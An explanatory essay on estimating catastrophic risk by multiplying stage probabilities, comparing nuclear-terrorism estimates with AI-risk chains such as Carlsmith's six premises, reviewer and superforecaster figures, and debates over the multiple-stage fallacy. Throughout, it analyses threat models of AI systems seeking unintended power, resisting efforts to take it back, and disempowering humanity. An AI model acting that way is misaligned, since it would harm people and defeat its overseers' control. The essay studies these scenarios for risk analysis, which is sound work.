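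The second part, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism: Phase II* (2023), examined the analyses that government agencies do. It found many analyses of narrow questions about nuclear terrorism and few of the overall risk. Individual agencies produce these assessments, which suit their own needs better than they suit decisions involving several agencies. The committee recommended that analysts list the possible outcomes and the paths to them, and state how the paths depend on one another.

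The first part also suggests that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones, and easier to explain. Bunn's policy comparisons support this, since his percentage reductions in risk barely depend on the size of the total risk. But relative risks aren't enough to decide how much to spend. A government might learn that removing uranium from a research reactor reduces the risk more than new border detectors would, but still need an estimate of the total risk to decide whether either is a better use of money than preparing for a pandemic.

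## Dividing the risk of AI catastrophe into steps

No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so researchers estimating the probability of one face the same problem as Bunn and Mueller, and some of them also multiply step probabilities. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimates the probability that by 2070 humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI systems. This estimate covers the whole world and the whole period, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by a number of attempts.

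### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, and a permanent loss of power might too. He is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

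His worry is that power helps with almost any goal. A system with slightly wrong objectives may therefore try to gain money, computers or influence that nobody meant it to have, and resist when people try to take them back. He divides this story into six premises, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65 percent | 65 percent |
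| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
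| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

The first number is a forecast of AI progress that Carlsmith does not defend in detail. He leaves a 20 percent chance that the second premise is false, because collections of specialised systems might do most useful work without planning or strategic awareness. He finds the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers train systems to score well on measurable behaviour and do not directly control the systems' aims, but tests should expose many problems before release, and companies have good reasons not to release systems they can't trust. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, though he doubts that every developer would heed them. He puts the fifth premise below even odds because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is still very far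 from the end of human control.

He is not confident in any of the six numbers. When he tries low and high values for the premises, the product ranges from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak test of whether the number of steps affects the result, because he was trying to keep the two versions consistent.

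Carlsmith regards 5 percent as a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build them without any strong incentive, out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Neither figure includes other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI systems for terrible ends.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, without saying which premises had changed. Even if he had become certain of the first two, the product of all six would have risen only to 9.9 percent. He must therefore have raised his probability for a later premise or become more worried about scenarios that the six premises leave out.

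### Twelve reviewers, one list of steps

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews, and twelve reviewers, among them philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, allowed it to publish their probabilities. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is each reviewer's own overall estimate:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 (with 2) | – | – | 95 (with 4 and 5) | over 77 |
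| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
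| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Most of the reviewers' overall estimates match the product of their answers. The main exception is Kokotajlo, whose answers multiply to 44 percent but who put the risk at 65 percent. He and Soares both worried that multiplying stages makes a risk look too small.

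The reviewers' highest estimate is more than three million times their lowest. Bunn and Mueller differ by a comparable factor, but much of their gap arises because Bunn divides the plot into three steps and Mueller into twenty. The reviewers all started from the same six premises, so people can use the same list of steps and still reach very different estimates if they disagree about how likely each step is.

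The estimate by Thorstad, a philosopher, accounts for much of the range. He gave the third premise 0.1 percent and the fifth 0.5 percent, which makes his estimate 32,000 times lower than it would be with Carlsmith's 40 percent for each. He wanted a stronger argument that capable systems would tend to seek power, and he doubted that people would lose control permanently. The second anonymous reviewer may have misunderstood the last premise. Without these two reviewers, the estimates range from 0.4 to 77 percent, a factor of about 190.

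Much of the remaining disagreement concerns how well people would respond once things started to go wrong. Aschenbrenner thought correcting problems would be fairly easy, because many rival AI systems would exist and some of them could help. Soares expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that they would fail to solve even a moderately hard technical problem. Wallace's total was low instead because he gave APS systems only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2070, though he was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about what they would do.

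### Do the reviewers' answers show that the premises are linked?

In 2023 an analyst calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for every pair of premises. Thirteen of the fifteen correlations were positive, so a reviewer who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. The two negative correlations were between the first and second premises and between the first and fourth.

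This evidence is thin because only about ten people supplied the numbers, and the fifteen pairs overlap, so they are not fifteen separate tests. Soares had also combined several premises into one answer. The analyst split each combined answer into equal parts, which guaranteed that Soares would look equally pessimistic about every premise in it.

Even a strong correlation would be between people's opinions, not between events. If the reviewers differ only in how competent they think governments are, the pessimists will give higher probabilities for several premises at once, and the correlations will be positive. Each reviewer's product can still be correct if every answer is conditional on the earlier premises, but we can't tell from the correlations whether the answers were conditional.

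They matter more to someone who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. If the third premise proved true, that would be some evidence that the pessimists understand AI better, and so a reason to raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth. The reviewers' outlook is then a common cause, much like a terrorist group's competence.

Nine reviewers gave a probability for every premise. Averaging their answers to each of the six premises and multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent. Multiplying each reviewer's answers together and averaging the nine products gives 11 percent. The first result is about half the second because averaging each premise separately ignores that some reviewers gave high probabilities at nearly every step.

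### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Carlsmith (2023) describes the exercise, which his employer paid for, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twenty-one superforecasters first filled in a survey independently. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

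The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises were 80, 90 and 58 percent, all higher than in Carlsmith's report. Their medians for the last three were 25, 5 and 40 percent, all much lower. The first three premises are twice as likely to all be true by their estimates as by Carlsmith's, but the last three are about fifty times less likely to all be true if the first three are. The superforecasters expected people to stay in control of powerful AI systems even though those systems would be hard to make safe.

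Their overall estimate was 1 percent, while the six medians multiply to only 0.2 percent. Each of them could still have been consistent, because the product of medians is generally not the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. One answers 20 and 90 percent, another 90 and 20, and the last 20 and 20. The median for each step is 20 percent, and the two medians multiply to 4 percent. But the forecasters' own products are 18, 18 and 4 percent, which have a median of 18 percent.

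Some of their other answers are harder to reconcile. They gave a 40 percent chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half what they gave to APS systems by the same date. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith questions whether that justifies so large a gap. If AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 percent.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He had read some of the superforecasters' written arguments and found few of them persuasive, and he notes that their record is less proven on long-range questions. He also thinks the sixth premise is largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. Replacing their 40 percent for that premise with his 95 percent would raise the product of the medians from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. The main disagreement would remain, because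 it is about whether AI systems that cause great damage would go on to disempower everyone.

### Froolow's simulation

All these estimates give one number per premise, whereas *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) used a range of answers for each. Froolow, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed somebody would invent AGI, had no 2070 deadline, and included an extra step to exclude catastrophes that people caused deliberately.

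The average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7 percent. When respondents estimated the whole risk directly, the average was 23.2 percent. The self-described experts' figures were higher by both methods, at 29.6 and 39.1 percent respectively.

Froolow then borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are, because no probability exceeds 100 percent. About half of the products were below 3 percent, and around one in twenty were 50 percent or more. Froolow's summary figure for the whole set is 1.6 percent.

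The main objection is that picking the answers separately treats them as independent. Suppose one respondent gives 20 percent at each of six steps and another gives 95 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006 percent and 74 percent, which average 37 percent. If a computer picks each answer at random from either person, the average product is only 3.6 percent, because most combinations contain several of the low answers. Few of these combinations match either person's view.

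The effect was smaller in the real survey, where keeping each respondent's answers together raised the average product from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent. The drop from 9.6 to 1.6 percent comes from summarising the same 5,000 products with a geometric mean of the odds instead of an ordinary mean, and is unrelated to independence. The geometric mean gives tiny products far more influence.

Froolow interprets the products as possible worlds, each with its own level of risk. If so, the ordinary mean is the right summary of the chance of a catastrophe, for the same reason as with the nuclear estimates. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the aim is to pool several forecasters' opinions about one event, and it has been more accurate for that in some tests. But pooling opinions this way means starting with each person's own product, which gives 2.3 percent. The survey can therefore support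 an estimate of 2 percent or 17 percent, depending on how one combines the respondents' differing estimates.

Froolow cares less about the 1.6 percent figure than about the spread, and argues that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. If the risk is either very low or very high, research that could determine which would be very valuable. But part of the spread comes from the random mixing of answers, so it overstates how likely the low-risk worlds are.

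### When steps resolve

A terrorist plot is usually secret, so outsiders rarely learn which steps a group has completed. Carlsmith's early premises are about public facts, and it is possible to check them as the years pass. By late 2026, AI agents plan and carry out long tasks and outdo leading experts in some kinds of research, and companies compete fiercely to build better ones. It is reasonable to treat the first two premises as true. Setting both to 1 leaves 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9 percent, about double the original product. The rest of the chain would update in the same way:

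| Premises known to be true | Chance of catastrophe on Carlsmith's numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 percent |
| 1 | 7.9 percent |
| 1 and 2 | 9.9 percent |
| 1 to 3 | 25 percent |
| 1 to 4 | 38 percent |
| 1 to 5 | 95 percent |

Confirming a premise divides the risk estimate by the probability previously assigned to that premise, so confirming the least likely premise raises the estimate most. Confirming the second premise, at 80 percent, multiplies the estimate by 1.25, whereas confirming the third, at 40 percent, would multiply it by 2.5.

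Setting the first two premises to 1 raises some people's estimates much more than others'. Wallace's five answers multiply to 1.7 percent, a third of Carlsmith's product. After the change, Wallace's figure is 21 percent, twice Carlsmith's adjusted figure, because almost all of Wallace's optimism came from doubt that APS systems would be feasible in time. Aschenbrenner's product rises fivefold, to 2.6 percent. Thorstad's rises nearly sevenfold but is still under two in a million.

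This calculation leaves the later probabilities unchanged, which is correct only if they don't depend on how the first two premises came true. Here they probably do. The 40 percent for the third premise was an average over every date before 2070 at which APS systems might become feasible, and Carlsmith remarked that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling them, but they arrived within about five. If that raises the probability of the third premise to 60 percent, the risk is 15 percent. On the other hand, developers can now study real systems, which might lower that probability.

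Years without damage also lower the estimate. Suppose that the trillion-dollar damage of the fourth premise can happen only if the third is true, and is equally likely to begin in any year from 2026 to 2070. If no such damage has happened by 2048, the risk falls from 9.9 to 5.7 percent, because less time remains for it to occur and because its absence is evidence that safe systems are not so hard to build. The third premise compares how hard two things are, so people may never all agree that it has come true.

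### Chains with more than one route

Two more recent works add routes to the chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has two paths to human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. A takeover turns out well only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. The probabilities of failure on these two points are p₃ and p₄. If p₃ is 30 percent and p₄ is 20 percent, a takeover ends badly 44 percent of the time. Adding the two would give 50 percent, but the formula multiplies p₄ by 1 − p₃ to avoid double-counting an AI that fails on both points.

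*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies the probability of a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI by the probability that, given that catastrophe, humanity fails to avoid a permanent end such as extinction. This doesn't require assuming that the two are independent. The paper adds a separate term for permanent outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, for example a gradual loss of power. Under its method, this term can be omitted only by explicitly assuming that it is zero. Carlsmith's chain has no such term. If people handed over control so smoothly that the damage never reached a trillion dollars, his fourth premise would be false and the product would not count the outcome.

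As with any chain, somebody still has to supply conditional probabilities that reflect how the steps depend on one another.

### Models of AI misuse

Researchers have recently tried to do this with data in models of how criminals might misuse AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn that simple ways of combining probabilities often assume independence without good reason. They quote a short chain from another group: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, multiplied by the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, multiplied by the probability that harm follows if someone does. Their own method estimates every step of an attack.

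Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has the same structure as Bunn's. It multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The researchers first estimate these factors for a world with little or no AI, using past cases and intelligence on criminal groups. They then estimate how much AI changes each factor.

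Dependence matters because a better AI system may raise all four factors together. Suppose AI has an even chance of doubling each factor and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the four are independent, expected damage rises about fivefold (1.5 to the fourth power). If they double together or not at all, it rises 8.5-fold, the average of 16 and 1.

Murray and colleagues deal with this partly by asking experts to estimate every factor for an AI system that reaches a given score on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. This holds the system's skill, a common cause of the factors, constant throughout the calculation. They arrange the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities directly depend on which others. Froolow's method mixes different people's answers. Murray and colleagues avoid this by running the simulation separately for each expert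 and combining the results only at the end.

This handles only the dependence that comes from the skills those two tests measure. A police campaign against ransomware gangs could reduce the number of attackers, their attempts and their success at once, whatever the scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists another tool for such cases, the copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one with a chosen degree of dependence. But the analyst has to choose that degree with little data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes how the cyber models fit a distribution to the experts' answers for each step and then run a Monte Carlo simulation. If the links between the steps are wrong, a longer simulation makes the result more precise but no more accurate.

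For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, and a lower total risk.

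In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and the systems they assessed are already out of date.

These models do have one advantage over Carlsmith's chain and Bunn's, which is that cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to test the models' predictions. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts AI will multiply the damage by ten and yearly losses barely change, analysts can look for the mistake.

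## The dispute over whether multiplying stages misleads about AI

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" for concluding that the existential risk from power-seeking AI was about 5 percent. He did not say which of Carlsmith's six probabilities was wrong, because his complaint was about the method. Others had already made this complaint. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* guessed that the fallacy was the main methodological reason why Carlsmith's estimate differed so much from the commenter's own.

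Most replies to Yudkowsky were about who had believed what, and hardly any discussed multiplication. Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the report as a flawed but helpful attempt to make reasoning public so that others could challenge it. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can yet call such probabilities bad, because the event has not happened. By contrast, Yudkowsky had first described the fallacy using a forecast that events could test.

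### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive: "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplying six 50 percent chances gives about 1.6 percent.

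By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four of Silver's six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but bettors in prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky responded with a Facebook post that named the multiple-stage fallacy. The term describes listing the stages on the way to an outcome, assigning a probability to each, and multiplying them to get a small number. He thought this could make almost anything look improbable, including things that then happen.

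Yudkowsky blamed three errors. The first is failing to use conditional probabilities. To judge the fifth stage, Silver had to imagine that Trump had already passed four, and ask what else would then be true. Even people who know this tend to revise their views too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. The second is overlooking possible ways to reach the outcome that skip some of the stages. The third is a preference for middling probabilities, which drives the product of any long list toward zero. He added that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

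A small model shows how much conditioning could have mattered. Suppose Silver had thought there was a one in five chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and that otherwise Trump had a 40 percent chance at each. Trump's chance of passing the first stage is 50 percent, as Silver said. But his chance of winning the nomination is 11 percent, and once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two is 72 percent. These inputs are invented and chosen to fit, but they are not strange, and they produce nearly the market's figure without any new polls.

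Silver reached a similar view. The MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2 or 5 percent had been too low, while 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. The political forecaster Sam Wang gave a different explanation in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), arguing that the data had long pointed to Trump and that Silver had gone beyond them without building a real statistical model. If so, a forecaster who ignored the polls and estimated Trump's chances in a single step could have made the same mistake. The 74 percent is also an imperfect test of Silver's numbers, because by then market prices also reflected how many votes Trump was getting, not just which stages he had passed.

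### The same errors in the nuclear estimates

Mueller's calculation is open to all three criticisms. He gives every barrier the same odds, ignoring what success at the early ones would reveal about a group. He also leaves the other routes to a bomb out of the product, and he multiplies twenty middling probabilities.

Yudkowsky's remark about motives is harder to apply to Mueller. Mueller is a sceptic with a long list of barriers, but he counted the fifth as one barrier when he could have counted it as three.

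Bunn mostly avoids the errors over conditioning and alternative routes, but his 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 are also fairly middling. Yudkowsky warned only about answers that are too low. Reluctance to use extreme numbers does lower the product of many likely steps, but in a short chain like Bunn's three steps, it can make the answer too high if one step is nearly impossible. If only one group in a thousand could turn the material into a working bomb, as the doubts of Wirz and Egger might suggest, Bunn's 0.4 is 400 times too large.

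### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman most harshly. Kaufman, a blogger, had applied the method to cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He had multiplied the chances of avoiding a long list of failures, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability in his cryonics model conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong, although he had said so only in a footnote. He had also tried to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived brain would be too expensive, because a society that got that far would have very cheap computers. He knew of no alternative route likely enough to include, since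 he gave physical revival, without scanning the brain into a computer, less than a 0.1 percent chance. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

He conceded that people find it hard to absorb a string of imagined surprises. He also admitted that his first version had too many "other" categories, which together gave cryonics a 75 percent chance of failing for unspecified reasons.

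A comment published with Yudkowsky's post shows how hard it is to condition each probability on the earlier steps having gone well. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3 percent chance that everything would go well through the long period in storage. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That would also make it more likely that somebody develops revival technology, so most of the later chances of failure should fall. Kaufman would have had to trace effects like this through about thirty probabilities.

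Kaufman's general defence was that the method works in business. For example, companies predict how many people will visit a website, sign up and pay by estimating the share who get through each step. According to Kaufman, this is much more accurate than guessing the final share directly. But a company can observe the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody can do that for frozen patients, terrorist groups with stolen uranium or AI systems seizing power.

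The success of such business forecasts shows that multiplication itself is sound, as the chain rule guarantees. A commenter on the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy?* jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky identified two real mistakes, treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly, but that too many people remember only the name. If a multiplied estimate is wrong, it must contain a wrong probability or leave out another route to the outcome, and a critic should be able to say which.

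Yudkowsky went further, writing that he had never reasoned this way and did not recommend it. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". The three errors he identified don't justify giving the method up, because an analyst can correct each of them. To reject it, he would have to show that people who use it do worse than people who estimate the whole probability at once, and people in the second group tend to overestimate how likely long plans are to succeed. Kaufman fairly objected that two examples were too few to show that the method does worse.

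*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) also argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, but reports no good evidence that this has happened in practice. It considers missing routes less important than most critics believe and attributes the low answers to misjudged conditional probabilities. People usually estimate a risk like this because somebody else thinks it is high. If the early stages unexpectedly happen, that is evidence that the other person understands the subject better, so they should move their estimates for the later stages toward that person's, even if they don't understand the reasons. Similarly, a trader who has lost money betting against the market on three unrelated shares should hesitate before doing so on a fourth.

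If the early steps in a chain like Carlsmith's happen, a sceptic about AI risk has good reason to raise the probabilities of the later ones. Likewise, a pessimist who lists everything that must go right for humanity to survive should become more hopeful about the rest if the first few things go right.

### Long lists of things that must go right

A long list can also make a danger look too large. Ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster at 1 percent each add up to 10 percent, but an analyst who is reluctant to write anything below 3 percent gets 30 percent. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and the arithmetic is much the same, because the probability that at least one thing goes wrong is one minus the probability that everything goes right. People rarely do the sum openly, and are more likely to call the case for disaster "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many things could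 cause it, without giving a total.

Nate Soares, the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, makes a disjunctive argument of this kind in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He thinks the path to survival is narrow, although he says people picture him predicting a narrow and unlikely path to catastrophe. In his view, survival requires about fifteen things to go right. For example, a leading AI company must have enough time to make its system safe, researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody can leak the technology.

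Soares gives no probability for any single condition. For all fifteen to have a 10 percent chance of holding, their conditional probabilities would typically need to be 86 percent. A reader could therefore find every condition quite likely and still conclude that humanity will probably not survive.

He expects the objection that this is the same fallacy in reverse, and he accepts part of it. The conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances. He says listing more problems cannot push his estimate below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, though he thinks that chance is small. His evidence includes the American response to COVID-19, when the federal government banned private testing.

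The effect is similar to that of competent terrorist groups on Mueller's odds. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that humanity is competent and has a 95 percent chance of meeting each of fifteen conditions, and that otherwise it has a 50 percent chance of meeting each. The average chance per condition is 54.5 percent, and multiplying fifteen of those together gives a chance of survival of about one in 9,000. The correct chance is 4.6 percent, some 400 times higher. Yet the chance of ruin falls only from 99.99 to 95 percent. Someone who already thinks ruin is nearly certain can ignore a common cause without changing that estimate much, but will greatly underestimate the chance of survival.

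Soares also admits that some conditions can stand in for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run company. A commenter named titotal raised a more serious problem. The list depends on a premise Soares never states, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI had only a 50 percent chance of doing so, a 90 percent chance of failing to meet the conditions would mean a 45 percent risk of ruin.

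Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low bar. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and in about 72 hours surpassed what people had learned in 2,500 years. He called this a strong hint rather than a proof. Go has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times without consequences, neither of which is true of overthrowing governments.

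### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a wider public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) stated a common objection in the title of a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided the argument into five stages and assigned probabilities to them.

His answer was a 2.6 percent risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long rebuttal and checked his paraphrase of the stages with the blogger. Harms describes five things, any one of which would prevent a catastrophe:

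| What could prevent it | Chance that it does, if nothing earlier has | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could plausibly seize power | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Ordinary training on human feedback makes such AIs safe | 70 percent | 27 percent |
| Researchers invent better methods that make them safe | 70 percent | 8.1 percent |
| People catch the AIs misbehaving and ban them worldwide | 60 percent | 3.2 percent |
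| The AIs are unable to defeat humanity | 20 percent | 2.6 percent |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that his probabilities were conditional on the failure of the earlier safeguards, and that people also err by not multiplying when they should. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who has passed three stages will very likely pass the rest. Even a misaligned AI that gave no warning, by contrast, might not be able to kill everyone.

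Harms replied that writing "conditional" beside a number does not make it conditional, and accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. He objected most to a remark that, taking "the outside view on each step", many steps in the argument for doom are uncertain. An outside view is an estimate based on general experience rather than study of the particular case. To show the problem, Harms split humanity's survival over the next century into a hundred yearly steps. If someone thinks a 99 percent chance of survival is a modest guess for a distant year such as 2093, and uses it for every year, the chance that AI kills everyone comes to 63 percent. Bentham's Bulldog would reject that conclusion, but could do so only by giving most years a chance of survival far above 99 percent.

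A conditioning error is most likely in his second and third stages, because he gives both a 70 percent chance of success. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that is some evidence that the problem is harder than he thought. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, that ordinary training always works if it is easy, and that every approach has a 40 percent chance of working if it is hard. Ordinary training then works 70 percent of the time, as he says. But if it fails, the problem must be hard, so better methods have only a 40 percent chance of working, and the total risk doubles to 5.2 percent. He could answer that his 70 percent for better methods already allows for this, and that he would otherwise have given them more. Either way, the correction is much smaller than the millionfold changes that a common cause can make to Mueller's product, because his chain has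 only five stages.

Harms's complaint about missing routes makes a bigger difference. People could misuse an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. One rogue system could hold everyone hostage even if most systems were safe, or humanity could gradually lose control through competition. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of 8 percent, about three times the 2.6 percent from his chain. The 2.6 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate of one danger, but a reader who took it for the whole risk from AI would be badly misled.

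Harms also objected to counting the 10 percent chance that nobody builds such an AI. Bentham's Bulldog told him that the 10 percent covered the whole future and included the possibility of a global ban. Harms, who wants such a ban, thinks the chance that people will act on a warning is a poor reason to call the warning exaggerated. Removing that stage raises the estimated risk only to 2.9 percent, so the disagreement is mainly about the other four stages.

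### Two dozen changes at once

The dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy?* reverses the roles, with an optimist accusing a pessimist of the fallacy. The pessimist, Doomimir, argues that people can correct AI systems only while the systems are weaker than people. He supposes that two dozen things change when the systems become stronger. Even if researchers foresee three-quarters of the changes, he argues, some of their solutions will fail the first time, and the first failure could be fatal.

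Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the trick Doomimir condemns in others. Suppose the correct probability of a claim is 90 percent, and a critic breaks it into 24 parts and gives each 95 percent. Multiplying these as if the parts were independent gives 29 percent. To get 90 percent, the critic would have to give each part 99.6 percent, which most people would hesitate to do. Simplicia concludes that the parts are probably not independent and that the critic has divided the claim badly.

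Only part of this argument follows. A common cause could make the whole claim 90 percent likely if the 95 percent figures are averages, but if they are conditional probabilities, 29 percent is correct. An extreme number may also be correct for a small part of a likely event.

Simplicia's example is more convincing than her rule. Image generators learned what hands and birds look like and which colours go together from the same data, though somebody could once have argued that no program would ever make attractive pictures because it would have to learn each of these things separately. But the generators also got many of them wrong at first, and developers improved them by studying the failures. Doomimir says people will be unable to do this with a superhuman AI.

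A commenter suggests looking at how developers deal with smaller problems. A team that regularly prevents problems deserves more confidence than one that discovers and fixes them only after they happen. The second team's record gives little reason to expect it to prevent the next problem. Conditioning on its past success can lower the estimate of future success, because that success came from repairs and the next problem may not allow any. Doomimir calls Simplicia's question stupid without answering it, and she is left asking the audience.

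### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The nuclear and AI arguments share one weakness. Anyone who accepts the opponent's total has to write numbers that look reckless on the author's own list:

| List | Outcome that needs every item | Typical chance per item for the author's total | Typical chance per item for the opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller's 20 barriers | Detonation | 50 percent (one in a million) | 87 percent (Bunn's 5.6 percent) |
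| Bentham's Bulldog's 5 stages | Catastrophe | 48 percent (2.6 percent) | 98 percent (Soares's 90 percent) |
| Soares's 15 conditions | Survival | 86 percent (10 percent) | 99.8 percent (Bentham's Bulldog's 97.4 percent) |

In both disputes, competence also affects the odds of several steps at once. Mueller doesn't account for this in his odds, whereas Soares allows in his estimate for the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence.

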